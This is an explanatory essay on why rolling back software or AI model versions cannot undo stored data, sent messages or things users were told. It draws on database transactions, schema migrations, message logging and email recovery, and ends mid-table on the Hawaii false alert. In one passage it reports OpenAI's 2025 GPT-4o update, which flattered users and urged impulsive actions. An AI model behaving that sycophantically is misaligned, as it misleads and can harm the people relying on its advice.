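# What rollback cannot undo: external side effects and persistent state

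## What a rollback restores and what it leaves in place

A rollback replaces a new version of software with the previous one. It is the usual first remedy for a faulty update, because going back to code that worked normally takes less time than finding the fault. Companies that run AI systems do the same with model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. A rollback changes what the software does from then on, but it does not undo what the faulty version already did, which may include saving records, sending messages, paying out money or telling people things that are untrue.

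### Releases, canaries and automatic rollback

A release is a new version of code, configuration or model weights that an operator puts into service. Configuration means the settings a program runs with. For a chatbot, these include the system prompt, the standing instructions the operator gives the model before every conversation. On Heroku, a platform that hosts other companies' applications, even changing a single setting creates a release, and so does a rollback. In the sample history in Heroku's documentation, version 49 is version 46 put back into service. Heroku deletes releases that are more than 30 days old and not among the 20 most recent, so an operator who notices a fault late may no longer have a version from before the fault to go back to.

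In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the operator compares their results with those of everyone else, the control group. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which the new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20), instead of the 20% that would fail in an immediate full release. If the canary's error rate moves too far from the control group's, the operator pauses the release and rolls it back. Amazon Web Services' *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends defining the failure conditions in advance so that software can restore the last version known to work without waiting for someone to decide.

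Google measures harm by the number of failed requests, which is reasonable for a website that shows prices. A customer whose page does not load tries again, and little is left to clean up once the errors stop. Google says in a footnote that the analysis covers availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rollback of a language model. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. An earlier trial with a small number of users had looked favourable. By Sunday it was clear that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night as a quick mitigation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which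 took about 24 hours. Some users could therefore have had the faulty version, with or without the changed prompt, for most of five days. OpenAI's account covers replacing the model and improving future testing. It describes no step to address the advice people had already received, and it is hard to say what such a step would have been.

### Three layers

A running service can be divided into three layers. The first is the program, which includes code, configuration and, in an AI system, weights. The second is persistent state, the data that the operator stores and that outlives the program that wrote it. This includes database records, files and the saved memory of an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools). The third is the outside world, including customers' inboxes, banks, other companies' computers and people's beliefs. A change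 in this third layer is an external effect, which lies outside the systems the operator can restore.

A rollback acts only on the first layer. According to Heroku's documentation, the rollback command restores the compiled code and settings of the chosen release, but not "Any state stored in add-ons or externally". Add-ons are attached services such as databases, and Heroku leaves the customer to reconcile their state with the restored release. One platform's manual is thin evidence for a general rule, but the limit follows from what a release is. Heroku saves a copy of the code and settings when it creates a release, but not of the application's data, so a rollback has no earlier data to restore.

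An operator could restore the data separately from a snapshot, a copy of the database saved at an earlier moment. But this would also discard any valid work recorded since then. A shop that restores last night's snapshot loses this morning's good orders along with the faulty records. CFEngine's *Rollout and Rollback*, part of the manual for a tool that administers large numbers of machines, discusses the extreme version of this, in which the operator destroys a machine and rebuilds it from a frozen image. This reliably returns the machine to its starting point, but it also wipes out every legitimate change the machine made in the course of its work.

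Leaving data in place can also cause problems, because the old code then has to run on data that newer code has written or changed. A Heroku rollback restores the settings that connect an application to its add-ons but leaves the add-ons as they are, so the operator has to check that the two are still compatible. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a more serious case, in which a new version compresses data before saving it and the old version cannot read the resulting files.

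A canary release doesn't keep the second layer separate either. Google warns that the canary and the control may share data stores, and that a faulty canary can harm the control through anything they share. The 5% limits how much traffic reaches the new program, but a record that the program writes to a shared database can be shown to any customer.

The CFEngine manual compares the general problem to opening a submarine's door under water, where closing the door again does not remove the water. It also calls the use of "rollback" for system upgrades a misappropriation, because administrators took the word from database engineering, where it implied a much stronger guarantee.

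### What the word meant in databases

In a database, a rollback restores the data to its previous state, under conditions that Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* set out in 1981. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them happen or none do. Until it finishes, the system can abort it and return every record to its previous value. The system logs the old and new values of each change, and undoes the transaction by working back through the log. It also hides unfinished changes from everyone else. Otherwise a second transaction might read one of them, rely on it and finish. Undoing the first would then require undoing the second, which is no longer possible because it has already finished.

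When a transaction finishes successfully it commits, and its effects become permanent. Gray sorted the actions inside a transaction by what an abort has to do about them:

- Unprotected actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is one.
- Protected actions are those that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary changes to database records are of this kind.
- Real actions are those that nothing can undo once they have happened. Gray's example is a cash dispenser: after the machine has handed over the notes, putting the old balance back in the database does not retrieve them.

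Gray illustrated the difference between actions that can be undone and those that can't with the story of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string served as a log that let him undo his walk in, but it could not revive the Minotaur he had killed. Gray's remedy for real actions, such as dispensing cash, was to delay them. The system logs the payout as pending and operates the dispenser only after the transaction has committed, so no cash leaves the machine for a withdrawal that later aborts.

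Once a transaction commits, it cannot be rolled back, and its effects can be changed only by further transactions. If a company underpays a worker, it makes a second payment for the difference (Gray calls this a compensating transaction), and the first payment stays in the books. Accountants have followed the same rule since the days of clay tablets. They annotate a mistake and add a new entry to correct it, but never alter the original entry.

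The word "rollback" is misleading here because it comes from databases, where it means undoing unfinished work. The transactions of Gray's day lasted a second or two, but an operator rolls back a release minutes or days later, when the faulty version has already committed everything it completed. Gray lists committing a transaction among the real actions, alongside dispensing cash. The database could have undone each change while it was in progress, but it no longer can by the time the operator withdraws the release.

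### Restoration and compensation

An effect can be repaired by restoration or compensation. Restoration returns something exactly to its earlier state. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, as a refund offsets an overcharge. An effect is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state and no compensation is adequate. A shop and a customer could reasonably disagree about whether a refund is adequate if it arrives a month after the overcharge, because the customer may have missed a bill in the meantime.

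Whether exact restoration is possible is less a matter of opinion. It depends on three conditions, which Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, state for the actions of AI agents but which apply just as well to a person or an ordinary program:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy from before the change.
2. Whoever wants to undo the change already has the power to write the earlier state back, without another person's help.
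3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private file with a saved copy can be fully restored. A bank transfer usually cannot, because the sender cannot write to the recipient's account, even though the sender's records may show exactly what both sides held beforehand. If a web page displayed someone's private address for ten minutes, the operator has the old page and the right to put it back, but restoring it does not affect a visitor who has already read the address. If nobody visited during those ten minutes, the same mistake is fully restorable. The kind of action therefore does not determine by itself whether a rollback can fully undo it. Delay tends to make things worse, since each further minute is another chance for somebody to look.

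An unfinished database transaction meets all three conditions by design. The log holds the old values, the system has the authority to write them back, and no one else can see the changes. Once the transaction commits, others can see them, and the third condition depends on who reads the data.

Better record-keeping helps with the first condition but does little for the other two. Gray discussed proposals for databases that keep every past value of every record, so that an accountant could look up the books as they stood at year-end. He thought most of the drawbacks were speed problems that engineers would eventually solve, but real devices were an exception. A teller machine pays out at a particular moment in the physical world, and Gray found it unclear how to treat the payout as one more version of a record.

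### A shop withdraws its assistant

An invented case brings several of these effects together. An online shop with 200,000 customers has an AI assistant that answers questions, takes orders and can pay refunds. The shop releases a new version to 5% of its customers, which is 10,000 people. After 40 minutes it notices that something is wrong and rolls the release back. The previous version returns to service and works properly, and the other 190,000 customers never dealt with the new one. By the usual measures of release engineering this is a success. In those 40 minutes, however, the new version has

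- written 600 orders to the shop's database in a new format,
- sent 300 emails,
- issued 50 refunds,
- shown 12 customers' addresses to strangers,
- told some customers the wrong warranty terms.

None of this is in the program layer. The orders are in the second layer, in a database the shop controls. The rest affects the outside world, though some of it is also in the second layer. A refund is both an entry in the shop's accounts and money on its way to a customer. The wrong warranty terms may remain in a saved transcript and in the memory of the customer who read them, and the shop can edit only the transcript.

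The shop's position is probably not unusual. Sinch (2026), a vendor of customer-communications services, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicated with customers. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figure doesn't show how often companies roll back in the strict sense because it also counts outright shutdowns. According to Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, nearly a third of organisations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, and 22% named brand risk or hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. The invented shop had both kinds of problem, with its customers' addresses and its warranty terms, and restoring the old version repairs neither. Another 16% named an inability to diagnose what had gone wrong.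 A company in that position can still withdraw its assistant, but it may have trouble even drawing up a list like the one above.

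## Stored data that the previous version cannot read

When the shop rolled back its assistant, 600 orders stayed in its database in a format that the restored version cannot read. The orders are real, so the shop has to ship them. It can run the old version on the data as it stands or restore the whole database from a snapshot taken before the release, but neither option works well.

### Running the old code on the new records

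Suppose the old version saves an order's price in pounds, in a field named `total`, so £24.99 is stored as 24.99. The new version saves the same price in pence, as 2499, in a new field named `total_pence`.

1. Before the release, every order has a `total`, and every server reads `total`.
2. The canary goes live. Its servers save new orders with `total_pence` only. They can still read the older orders, because the developers kept the code for `total`.
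3. The old servers, which handle the other 95% of customers, use the same database. When one of them opens a new order, perhaps to add up the day's sales, it finds no `total` and stops with an error. This can happen before anyone has rolled anything back.
4. The shop rolls back. No server writes `total_pence` any more, but 600 orders contain it, and the only code that could read them has just gone out of service.

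The rollback has made things worse for these 600 orders, but the shop can at least see from the clear error that something is wrong. If the new version had kept the name `total` and put 2499 in it, the old code would have read the order without an error and treated it as a sale of £2,499.

The old code can also damage the new records. If a customer changes a delivery address, the old version may load the order and save only the fields it handles, which deletes `total_pence`. AWS generally designs its software to keep any field it doesn't recognise when it writes a record back.

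Amazon's engineers found that changes of this kind, which they call protocol changes, are the most common reason for being unable to roll back. The term also covers changes to the messages servers send each other. A mismatch in messages ends once every server runs the same version again, but stored records remain unreadable to the previous version until somebody converts them.

### Restoring the snapshot instead

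Suppose the release began at 10:00, and at 40 minutes past the hour the shop restores a snapshot taken when it began. Every order left in the database is readable, but the 600 orders are gone, along with everything else customers did in those 40 minutes. If the other 190,000 customers ordered at the same rate as the canary's 10,000, they placed 11,400 valid orders. The shop would be deleting 12,000 orders to fix the format of 600. It may also have already charged customers for many of them, and restoring the snapshot doesn't refund those charges.

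The canary limits how many records the faulty version writes, but not how much data is lost by restoring a snapshot. The snapshot covers the whole database, so restoring it discards every write from the shop since it was taken, and the loss grows with every minute before the restore.

The Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores files across many machines, has a separate procedure for each route. In Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Rolling Upgrade*, a "downgrade" restores the old software but keeps any changes users made to their files during the upgrade. Administrators can do this only if both versions use the same storage layout. A "rollback" in Hadoop's sense also returns the data to its state before the upgrade. It works even when the layout has changed, but files created since the upgrade began become unavailable, deleted files come back, and the whole system has to go offline. Administrators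 lose both options once they finalise the upgrade. Stackable's tool for running HDFS supports the downgrade but not the rollback, according to its manual, *Upgrading HDFS*.

The shop's third option is to write a small program that converts the 600 orders back to pounds by dividing by 100. This would work because the division loses no data. But customers have to wait while someone writes and tests the program, and the old version keeps failing on those orders until the program has run.

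### Changing the format in two releases

AWS avoids the problem by spreading a format change over two releases. Its example is a service that switches its stored data from XML to JSON, two common text formats for structured data.

| Version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML |
| V2, "prepare" | XML and JSON | XML |
| V3, "activate" | XML and JSON | JSON |

V2 makes no visible difference, because no JSON exists yet. If V2 is faulty, the operator can return to V1, which can still read every file. V3 then starts writing JSON. Because V2 reads both formats, servers still running it can read the new files during the rollout, and the operator can return to V2 if V3 is faulty.

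The operator can undo either step on its own but cannot go from V3 back to V1, because V1 can't read the files that V3 has written. Amazon's engineers therefore wait between the two steps, usually for a few days, to be reasonably sure that they won't need V1 again. They also check that every server has received V2, because deployment tools often report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a server left on V1 would fail on the first JSON file it opened. The code for reading XML has to stay until somebody has rewritten every old file as JSON.

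Before a release, the engineers rehearse the rollback in a test environment. They install the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then go back to the old one, with realistic traffic at each stage. One earlier test environment had a single server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side, and the errors appeared only in production.

With this method, the shop would first have released a version that reads `total_pence` but still writes `total`. A few days later it would have released the canary, and rolling that back would have left all 600 orders readable. The method depends on somebody noticing that a release changes a format. In another of Amazon's examples, the only change is to one number, the interval at which two servers signal to each other that they are running.

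### Renaming a column

*Zero Downtime Deployment with a Database* (Grzejszczak, 2016) gives the example of renaming the column `last_name` to `surname` in a database table of people. Renaming the column in one step immediately breaks the old version of the program, which tries to save names in a column that no longer exists. Rolling back the program doesn't help, because the database keeps the new column name.

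The program and the database cannot change at the same instant, as Barnett explains in *Backward compatible database changes*, and on a large table the database change alone can take hours or more than a day. The usual solution is to expand and then contract. Developers add the new column beside the old one, move the data and the program over to it, and then delete the old column. Grzejszczak does this in three releases after the original version.

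| Version | Change to the table | Reads | Writes | Can return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `last_name` | `last_name` | |
| 2 | adds `surname` and copies the names into it | `surname`, or `last_name` if that is empty | both | version 1 |
| 3 | allows `last_name` to be empty | `surname` | `surname` | version 2 |
| 4 | deletes `last_name` | `surname` | `surname` | version 3 |

Version 2 is the expansion. It writes every name to both the old column and the new one, so version 1 would find everything it needs after a rollback. The new column must allow empty values because version 1 never fills it in. If the column required a value, the database would reject every new person that version 1 tried to save. Any name that version 1 changes after a rollback will be out of date in the new column, so the developers have to copy the names from the old column again before they retry version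 2.

Once version 3 is live, people who register have a `surname` but no `last_name`, so after a rollback, version 1 would show them without a family name. An engineer could still repair this by copying the names back into the old column. Version 4 then deletes that column. After that, a rollback can only go to version 3, because versions 1 and 2 both write to `last_name`.

Grzejszczak promises a safe rollback of only one version, arguing that keeping several old versions compatible would be extremely difficult and costly. The guarantee therefore does not cover a fault that goes unnoticed for two releases. Barnett's six-step sequence switches reads to the new column in one release and stops writes to the old column in a later one. In between, the old column stays up to date, so developers who find a problem with the new column can go back to reading the old one.

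### Deletions and lossy conversions

In a rename, the new column holds the same names as the old one, so an engineer could rebuild `last_name` from `surname` even after version 4. After a true deletion, there is nothing to rebuild from. GitLab, whose platform stores and builds other organisations' software, requires its developers to write an undo step for each database change. The sample code in GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* deletes the column that records when each user was last updated, and the undo step adds the column back empty. The old program runs again without errors, so the recovery could easily look successful, but every date is missing.

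GitLab spreads the deletion of a database column over three monthly releases. The first stops the program from using the column, the second deletes the column, and the third removes the leftover instruction to ignore it. Barnett suggests hiding or renaming an old column before deleting it. If a forgotten program still uses the column, renaming it causes an error but doesn't lose any data.

A lossy conversion deletes some of the original information. A conversion can be reversed exactly only if different old values always become different new values, as they do when pounds are converted to pence. If the shop's new version had instead rounded prices to whole pounds, a stored 25 could have been anything from £24.50 to £25.49, and no program could work out the original price from that number alone. The shop might still recover it from another record, such as a payment receipt.

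Expand-and-contract helps with lossy conversions too, because the original values stay in the old column during the trial. The loss becomes permanent when somebody deletes that column, perhaps months after the release that introduced the rounding.

Sometimes the loss is intentional. GitLab's *Decouple the post-deploy migration execution from patch releases* lists a clean-up that erased passwords leaked into saved error messages. A full restore from a snapshot would have brought the passwords back, just as a Hadoop rollback brings back files that users deleted.

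### What studies of failed upgrades have found

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems, including HDFS and the database Cassandra. They searched the systems' public bug reports for the word "upgrade", in the titles of reports from before 2018 and in the full text of later ones. They kept only valid bugs that developers had resolved, drew cases at random from each system in turn, and excluded faults that would have occurred without an upgrade. Two investigators analysed each case independently. Cassandra and HDFS supplied 82 of the 123 failures, so the results apply more to data storage software than to software in general.

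In 77 of the 123 failures (63%), two versions interpreted the same data differently. Another third came from the upgrade procedure interfering with normal operation, and the few remaining cases involved settings or outside libraries. Of the 77 incompatibilities, 60% (roughly 46) concerned stored data and 40% concerned messages between machines. In about two thirds of the 77, one version could not parse what the other wrote, as with the shop's missing `total`. In the rest, it could parse the data but took it to mean something else, as with £2,499.

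Two thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of every kind. Twenty involved lost or corrupted data. In one HDFS case, the new version loaded an old record of the file system but skipped part of it, and later saved the incomplete record. The next time it loaded that record, all the files were lost. Of the 112 failures that could be dated, 70 were discovered only after the version's public release.

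The study offers less evidence about recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that a failed upgrade can corrupt stored data in ways that a rollback won't easily repair, and they cite a 2014 upgrade at Dropbox that took about two days to fix. But they did not count how many of their 123 cases a rollback would have fixed. They also point out that users who solved a problem by rolling back may never have reported it. The sample therefore probably contains too few successful rollbacks, and it isn't evidence that rollback usually fails.

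Their clearest example of a blocked rollback came from a testing tool they built, which found 20 further failures. When an operator upgraded Cassandra from version 3.11.4 to 4.0, the new version could not handle an older type of table and failed to start. But it had already written entries to the commit log, the file from which the database recovers after a crash. Version 3.11.4 could not read those entries and crashed too, so neither version would start, even though the new one had never served any users.

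That tool reused tests that developers had written by hand, which limited what it could find. Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, generate the tests automatically. The technique is fuzzing, in which a program produces huge numbers of random inputs and builds new ones from those that led to something unusual. Fuzzing normally depends on running tests very quickly, but upgrading a storage system takes tens of seconds or even minutes. UpFuzz tries to spend that time only on promising cases:

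1. It generates settings and a series of ordinary commands, such as creating a table, adding rows and dropping a column, and runs them on the old version.
2. It inspects the data that the old version is about to save, looking for combinations it has not seen before. It gives priority to data whose definition in the source code differs between the two versions.
3. If the test looks unpromising, it may skip the upgrade. Otherwise it shuts the system down and starts the new version on the same stored data.
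4. It looks for crashes and error messages, and sends the same queries to both versions to see whether the answers differ.

Comparing answers matters because some of these faults produce no error. In one Cassandra bug, a query for one row returned two after an upgrade. This happened only if the table's last column had been dropped and a row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block, a combination few people would think to test.

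UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown format failures, eight in Cassandra, four in the database HBase and three in HDFS. Six crashed the whole system and four lost or corrupted data. In one of them, data that a user had deleted came back after the upgrade. Developers have confirmed eight of the 15 and fixed three of those. In 24-hour trials that the researchers ran three times, seven of the failures appeared only when the analysis of saved data was switched on. These results are strong evidence that the method finds real faults that conventional testing misses, since these are mature systems with only one or two such bugs reported in a typical year.

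The study is weaker evidence about rollback, because all 15 failures occurred when new code read old data, whereas a rollback requires old code to read new data. The researchers also replayed ten known bugs, and one of them, in HDFS, appeared whenever they downgraded the system. The tests covered only small groups of machines that all stopped and restarted together. An operator who wants to know whether a rollback will work still has to rehearse one, as Amazon's engineers do.

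### Correcting forward

Some engineers conclude that operators should repair faults with new code instead of relying on rollback. Dan McKinley, a software engineer, made this case in an essay from around 2017. He argued that a running website has a current state rather than real versions. That state consists of the program, its databases, its users' browsers and other running copies of the program, and a rollback changes only one part of it.

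McKinley demonstrates this with a cache, a store of recent answers that saves a program from querying the database every time. A faulty version writes the letter x to the cache where a number belongs, then crashes when it reads the x back. The operator restores the old version, which reads the same x and crashes too. A few new lines of code fix this by discarding the bad value and fetching the number from the database again.

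McKinley also argues that developers who believe they can reverse any mistake will take more risks, and that an operator in a panic may press a rollback button without checking whether it is safe. McKinley would rather have developers install new code switched off, turn it on for gradually more users, keep a switch for turning it off again, and fix faults with small further changes, but accepts a complete rollback as a last resort.

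Turning a feature off with a switch resembles rollback in that it restores the earlier behaviour and leaves the same records behind, but it keeps the newer program in place. If the shop had put only the writing of `total_pence` behind a switch, it could have turned that off and continued to read the 600 orders. Amazon's V2 uses the same arrangement.

Correcting forward is clearly right when the old version cannot run on the current data, as with the x in the cache or a column that no longer exists. It also makes sense when the fault is small and somebody understands it. It works badly when nobody knows the cause, or when writing and installing a fix takes a long time. GitLab says this takes six hours or more for its own website. If the shop's canary had run for six hours at the same rate, it would have written 5,400 unreadable orders instead of 600, and sent 2,700 emails instead of 300.

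GitLab has been unable to roll back many times. It makes its more disruptive database changes, such as deleting columns, after a new version is already running, and after that it cannot return to the previous version. This applies even when the database change has nothing to do with the fault, as happened in one incident. In 2022, according to GitLab's *The post-deploy migrations execution is changing*, the company separated these changes from the installation of new versions so that it could choose when to give up the option of rolling back.

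By July 2026 GitLab had also barred database changes from security fixes unless designated staff approve an exception. The rule appears to have little downside. Of about 1,274 security fixes, only 16 had included a database change, and only one of those changes was itself the fix. The others were housekeeping or cleaned up existing data, which GitLab can do later, once it knows that the new program works.

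The shop can also combine the two approaches by rolling back first, which stops the new version from writing more orders, and then converting the 600 with a script. Before rolling back, it should check whether the old version keeps fields it doesn't recognise when it saves an order. If the old version drops them, any customer who edits one of the 600 orders before the script has converted it will erase the only record of its price.

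## Messages already sent and results already seen

A script can convert the 600 unreadable orders because they are in the shop's own database, but the shop cannot take back the 300 emails, which are in customers' inboxes, mostly on mail servers that other companies run. It can only decide in advance how and when to send emails, and send corrections afterwards. Engineers worked out the basic rules decades ago for a narrower problem, in which a program crashes and loses the record of what it has sent.

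### The output commit problem

A long-running program can protect its work against crashes by saving checkpoints, which are records of its state. After a crash, it returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the lost work. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews ways of doing this when several programs exchange messages. If one program returns to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to go back too. Otherwise the receiver holds a message that the sender has no record of sending. In the worst case, the rollbacks can spread until every program is back at the beginning, which engineers call the domino effect.

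Rollback can't unprint a character or return a customer to a checkpoint, so the survey models everything outside the system as one additional program, the outside-world process. This process exchanges messages with the others, but it never fails, cannot roll back, and stores nothing that could help with recovery. The survey's test of a correct recovery, taken from a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini, is that the system's internal state afterwards must be consistent with what outsiders saw it do before the failure. The system may recover to a state it was never in, as long as it could have reached that state without a crash while showing outsiders the same behaviour.

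Suppose Ann and Ben order the shop's last kettle at almost the same moment.

1. The program receives Ann's order first and emails her that the kettle is hers.
2. It crashes before saving either order.
3. It restarts from a checkpoint made before the orders came in. The shop's website submits both orders again, and this time Ben's arrives first.
4. The program sells the kettle to Ben, and Ann has an email that contradicts the shop's records.

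To prevent this, the program must save both orders, and the sequence in which they arrived, before it sends the email. If it then crashes, it can replay the orders in the same sequence, so Ann still gets the kettle. If it crashes before saving them, Ann has not received an email, and the shop can sell the kettle to either customer. The output commit problem is how to ensure, before sending a message, that no later failure can lose the state that produced it. The outside world may be unable to resend incoming messages, so a common approach is to save each one before processing it.

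All this saving takes time. Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish the delay before a message leaves from the general slowdown of the system. The size of each depends on the recovery method.

| Method | Before a message can leave | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated checkpoints | all the programs save a joint checkpoint | long delay for each message |
| Pessimistic logging | nothing extra, because each program logs every input before acting on it | slower work all the time |
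| Optimistic logging | the programs whose inputs affected the message make sure they have logged them | less slowdown, but a longer delay for messages and harder recovery |
| Causal logging | the sending program saves log information it already holds | complicated recovery |

The survey rates output commit as impossible if programs save checkpoints without coordination. Every commercial message-logging system it covers used pessimistic logging, because it makes recovery simpler.

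Strom and Yemini, who devised optimistic logging, give an example with a printer in their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*. One program receives an input, m6, and in response sends a message to a second program, which then sends a page to the printer. The second program has logged that message, but the first has not yet logged m6. The page has to wait, because m6 could still be lost if the first program crashes. Messages inside the system carry a list of the inputs they depend on and don't have to wait, since the receiving program can roll back. The system can also send output early to a cooperative receiver, such as a database that will hold its work until it is told to commit or abort.

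Output commit ensures that the system still has the state that produced a message, but not that the message is true. The shop's new version may have saved everything properly before it emailed the wrong warranty terms, and a perfect recovery from a crash would have reproduced the same email.

### Holding messages back

Gray's cash dispenser pays out only after the transaction has committed. A shop can also hold each email for a fixed time after the commit, in case somebody discovers a fault. The shop sent its 300 emails over 40 minutes, or 7.5 a minute. With a ten-minute hold, 75 would still have been waiting when the shop rolled back, and the other 225 would already have gone out. Stopping all 300 would have required a hold of more than 40 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a newsletter, but a customer who is waiting to reset a password will give up or ask again.

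A hold also helps only if somebody notices the fault in time and stops the queue. Rolling back the assistant doesn't empty the queue, because the waiting emails are stored data. Unless the shop removes them, they will go out on schedule even though the version that wrote them is no longer running.

### Writing the message and the data together

When the shop's program accepts an order, it has to save the order in the database and pass a confirmation to an email service. It cannot normally do both in a single transaction, because the email service is a separate system. According to arc42's *transactional outbox*, a crash between the two steps either loses the message or produces a "ghost event", a message about a change that the database then rolled back.

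An outbox is a table of outgoing messages in the same database as the orders. The program uses it as follows:

1. In one transaction, it saves the order and puts the confirmation in the outbox.
2. A separate program, the relay, picks up unsent messages and passes them on.
3. Once the receiving system acknowledges a message, the relay marks it as sent.

Richardson's *Pattern*, a guide to this design, says the relay is guaranteed to send a message if and only if the transaction commits. Ann would therefore get her email only if the database contained her purchase. But *Pattern* also points out that a developer can forget to write a message to the outbox.

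The outbox makes delivery more reliable for false messages as well as true ones. After a rollback, the relay keeps sending whatever messages the withdrawn version committed, so the shop has to stop the relay as well as the assistant. The outbox also gives the shop the text of each message and a record of whether it has been sent, provided the shop doesn't delete old entries.

### Preventing duplicates

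The relay can crash after passing on a message but before marking it as sent. When it restarts, it sends the message again. The receiver must therefore be idempotent, meaning that handling a message twice has the same effect as handling it once. Particular Software, which makes tools for exchanging messages between programs, warns in its documentation that this is often difficult.

One way to prevent duplicate messages is to attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. The key for a confirmation email might be `order-417-confirmation`. The email service stores the key when it carries out the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result and does not send the email again. Strom and Yemini's patent used numbered messages for much the same purpose. A program could discard a message if it had already processed one with that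 number.

The sender must reuse the key whenever it repeats a request. If the relay generated a new random key for each attempt, the service could not recognise the second attempt as a repeat. Similarly, if the old and new versions build their keys differently, the old version could, after a rollback, confirm an order that the new version had already confirmed. The receiver must also keep its keys for as long as anyone might retry. With AI agents, an outside service may act before the agent has recorded the result, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes. *ACRFence* (2026) also found that restored agents phrase the repeated request differently, which defeats duplicate detection.

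An idempotency key prevents only the second copy. If the first email was wrong, the customer still receives it once.

### An email store that replays the past

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took on a harder case, in which the software or its settings are faulty and users have already seen the results. They built a system around an ordinary email server that lets its operator undo a mistake without losing the mail that arrived since. Their method starts from a snapshot, as an ordinary restore does, but then repeats the work that the restore would otherwise discard. It has three steps:

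1. **Rewind.** The operator returns everything stored on the server, including the operating system, to a time before the fault.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the fault. This can mean changing a spam filter, leaving out a bad update or even replacing the mail software.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the deliveries and user requests from the intervening period on the repaired server.

Replay depends on a log of what users intended. A proxy program between the users and the server records each request before the server processes it. When a user deletes a message, the log contains the instruction to delete it. The log doesn't contain the resulting changes to the disk, because copying those back would overwrite the repair with what the faulty server wrote. The log can also include mail that a misconfigured server wrongly rejected, which a log kept inside the server would probably have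 missed.

Brown and Patterson needed only 13 kinds of request to cover the most commonly used email functions. Email programs often identify a message by its position in a folder, and that position changes when other messages are added or removed. Replaying "delete message 5" might remove the wrong message, so the system gives each message a permanent identifier and uses that in the log.

### What the user has already seen

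Replay during a repair is supposed to change some results. For example, a corrected spam filter might remove 50 junk messages from a mailbox. The user needs no explanation if they never saw the messages, but will be confused if one they read yesterday disappears.

To tell these cases apart, the system stores a hash of most results it shows to a user. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes if the text does. During replay the system computes the hash again and compares the two. It records an inconsistency if a message or folder the user had seen is missing or altered, or if a command that originally worked now fails. It ignores new messages and changes of order, which people barely notice in email.

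The system then compensates, usually by putting a message in the user's mailbox that apologises for the change and explains it. If a user had saved a message to a folder that no longer exists after the repair, the system creates a replacement folder inside one called Lost&Found. The replacement has the old folder's identifier, so later requests in the log still reach it.

Users may also have made decisions because of what they saw. Someone might have deleted a message after reading a version that the repair has now changed. The system can't determine why they deleted it, so the general design is to cancel later actions that could destroy data, tell the user, and let them decide. If the server refused to create a folder because of its name, the user probably chose another name, so the system doesn't create the first folder on replay, even if the repaired server would now allow it.

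Brown and Patterson handle rejected mail differently because a short delay can prevent the problem. When an ordinary mail server cannot deliver a message, it sends a notice called a bounce. Their server holds the final bounce, typically for four hours, but immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed and that it will keep trying. If the operator fixes the fault within that time, replay delivers the message. After the final bounce has been sent, replay does not deliver the message, because the sender may have resent it or telephoned instead.

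In the recovery methods that Elnozahy and colleagues surveyed, a system never rolls back past anything it has shown to the outside world. Brown and Patterson allow such rollbacks and explain the resulting contradictions to the people who might notice them. Their approach is more useful after a faulty release, when the operator wants the results to change. It works for email because people already put up with late messages and with notices that a virus filter has removed an attachment, but it would be harder to accept in a bank's ledger.

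### What the email store cost to run

Brown and Patterson tested the system with 10,000 simulated users at the load an internet provider might see at its daily peak. It added between 62 milliseconds, for an empty delivery session, and 484 milliseconds, for the median session in which a user read mail. These delays are spread over a whole session from login to logout, so few users would notice them.

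The log took up about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, and 71% of it was copies of incoming mail. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of history for all 10,000 users. The storage figure is an estimate that excludes meaningless data written by a bug, which had more than doubled the size of the log.

Recovery was slower. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, although the storage equipment could restore a snapshot in about eight seconds if the operator gave up the option to reverse the rewind. Replay ran at 1.3 times the speed of the original traffic, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes and a full day more than 18 hours. During this time, users can read their mail but not change anything, and new mail has to wait. Brown and Patterson found the replay speed somewhat disappointing and blamed it mainly on opening and closing a separate connection for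 each request.

These tests show that 2003 hardware could handle the method. No human operators took part, so the tests don't show that operators would recover from real faults more successfully. They also don't show that users would accept the explanations. The test sent all mail to the store itself, not to other people's servers, and Brown and Patterson explicitly decline to attempt "unsending" email on the internet. Their system can change a mailbox that its operator controls, but the shop's customers keep their mail elsewhere.

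### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the findings of an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
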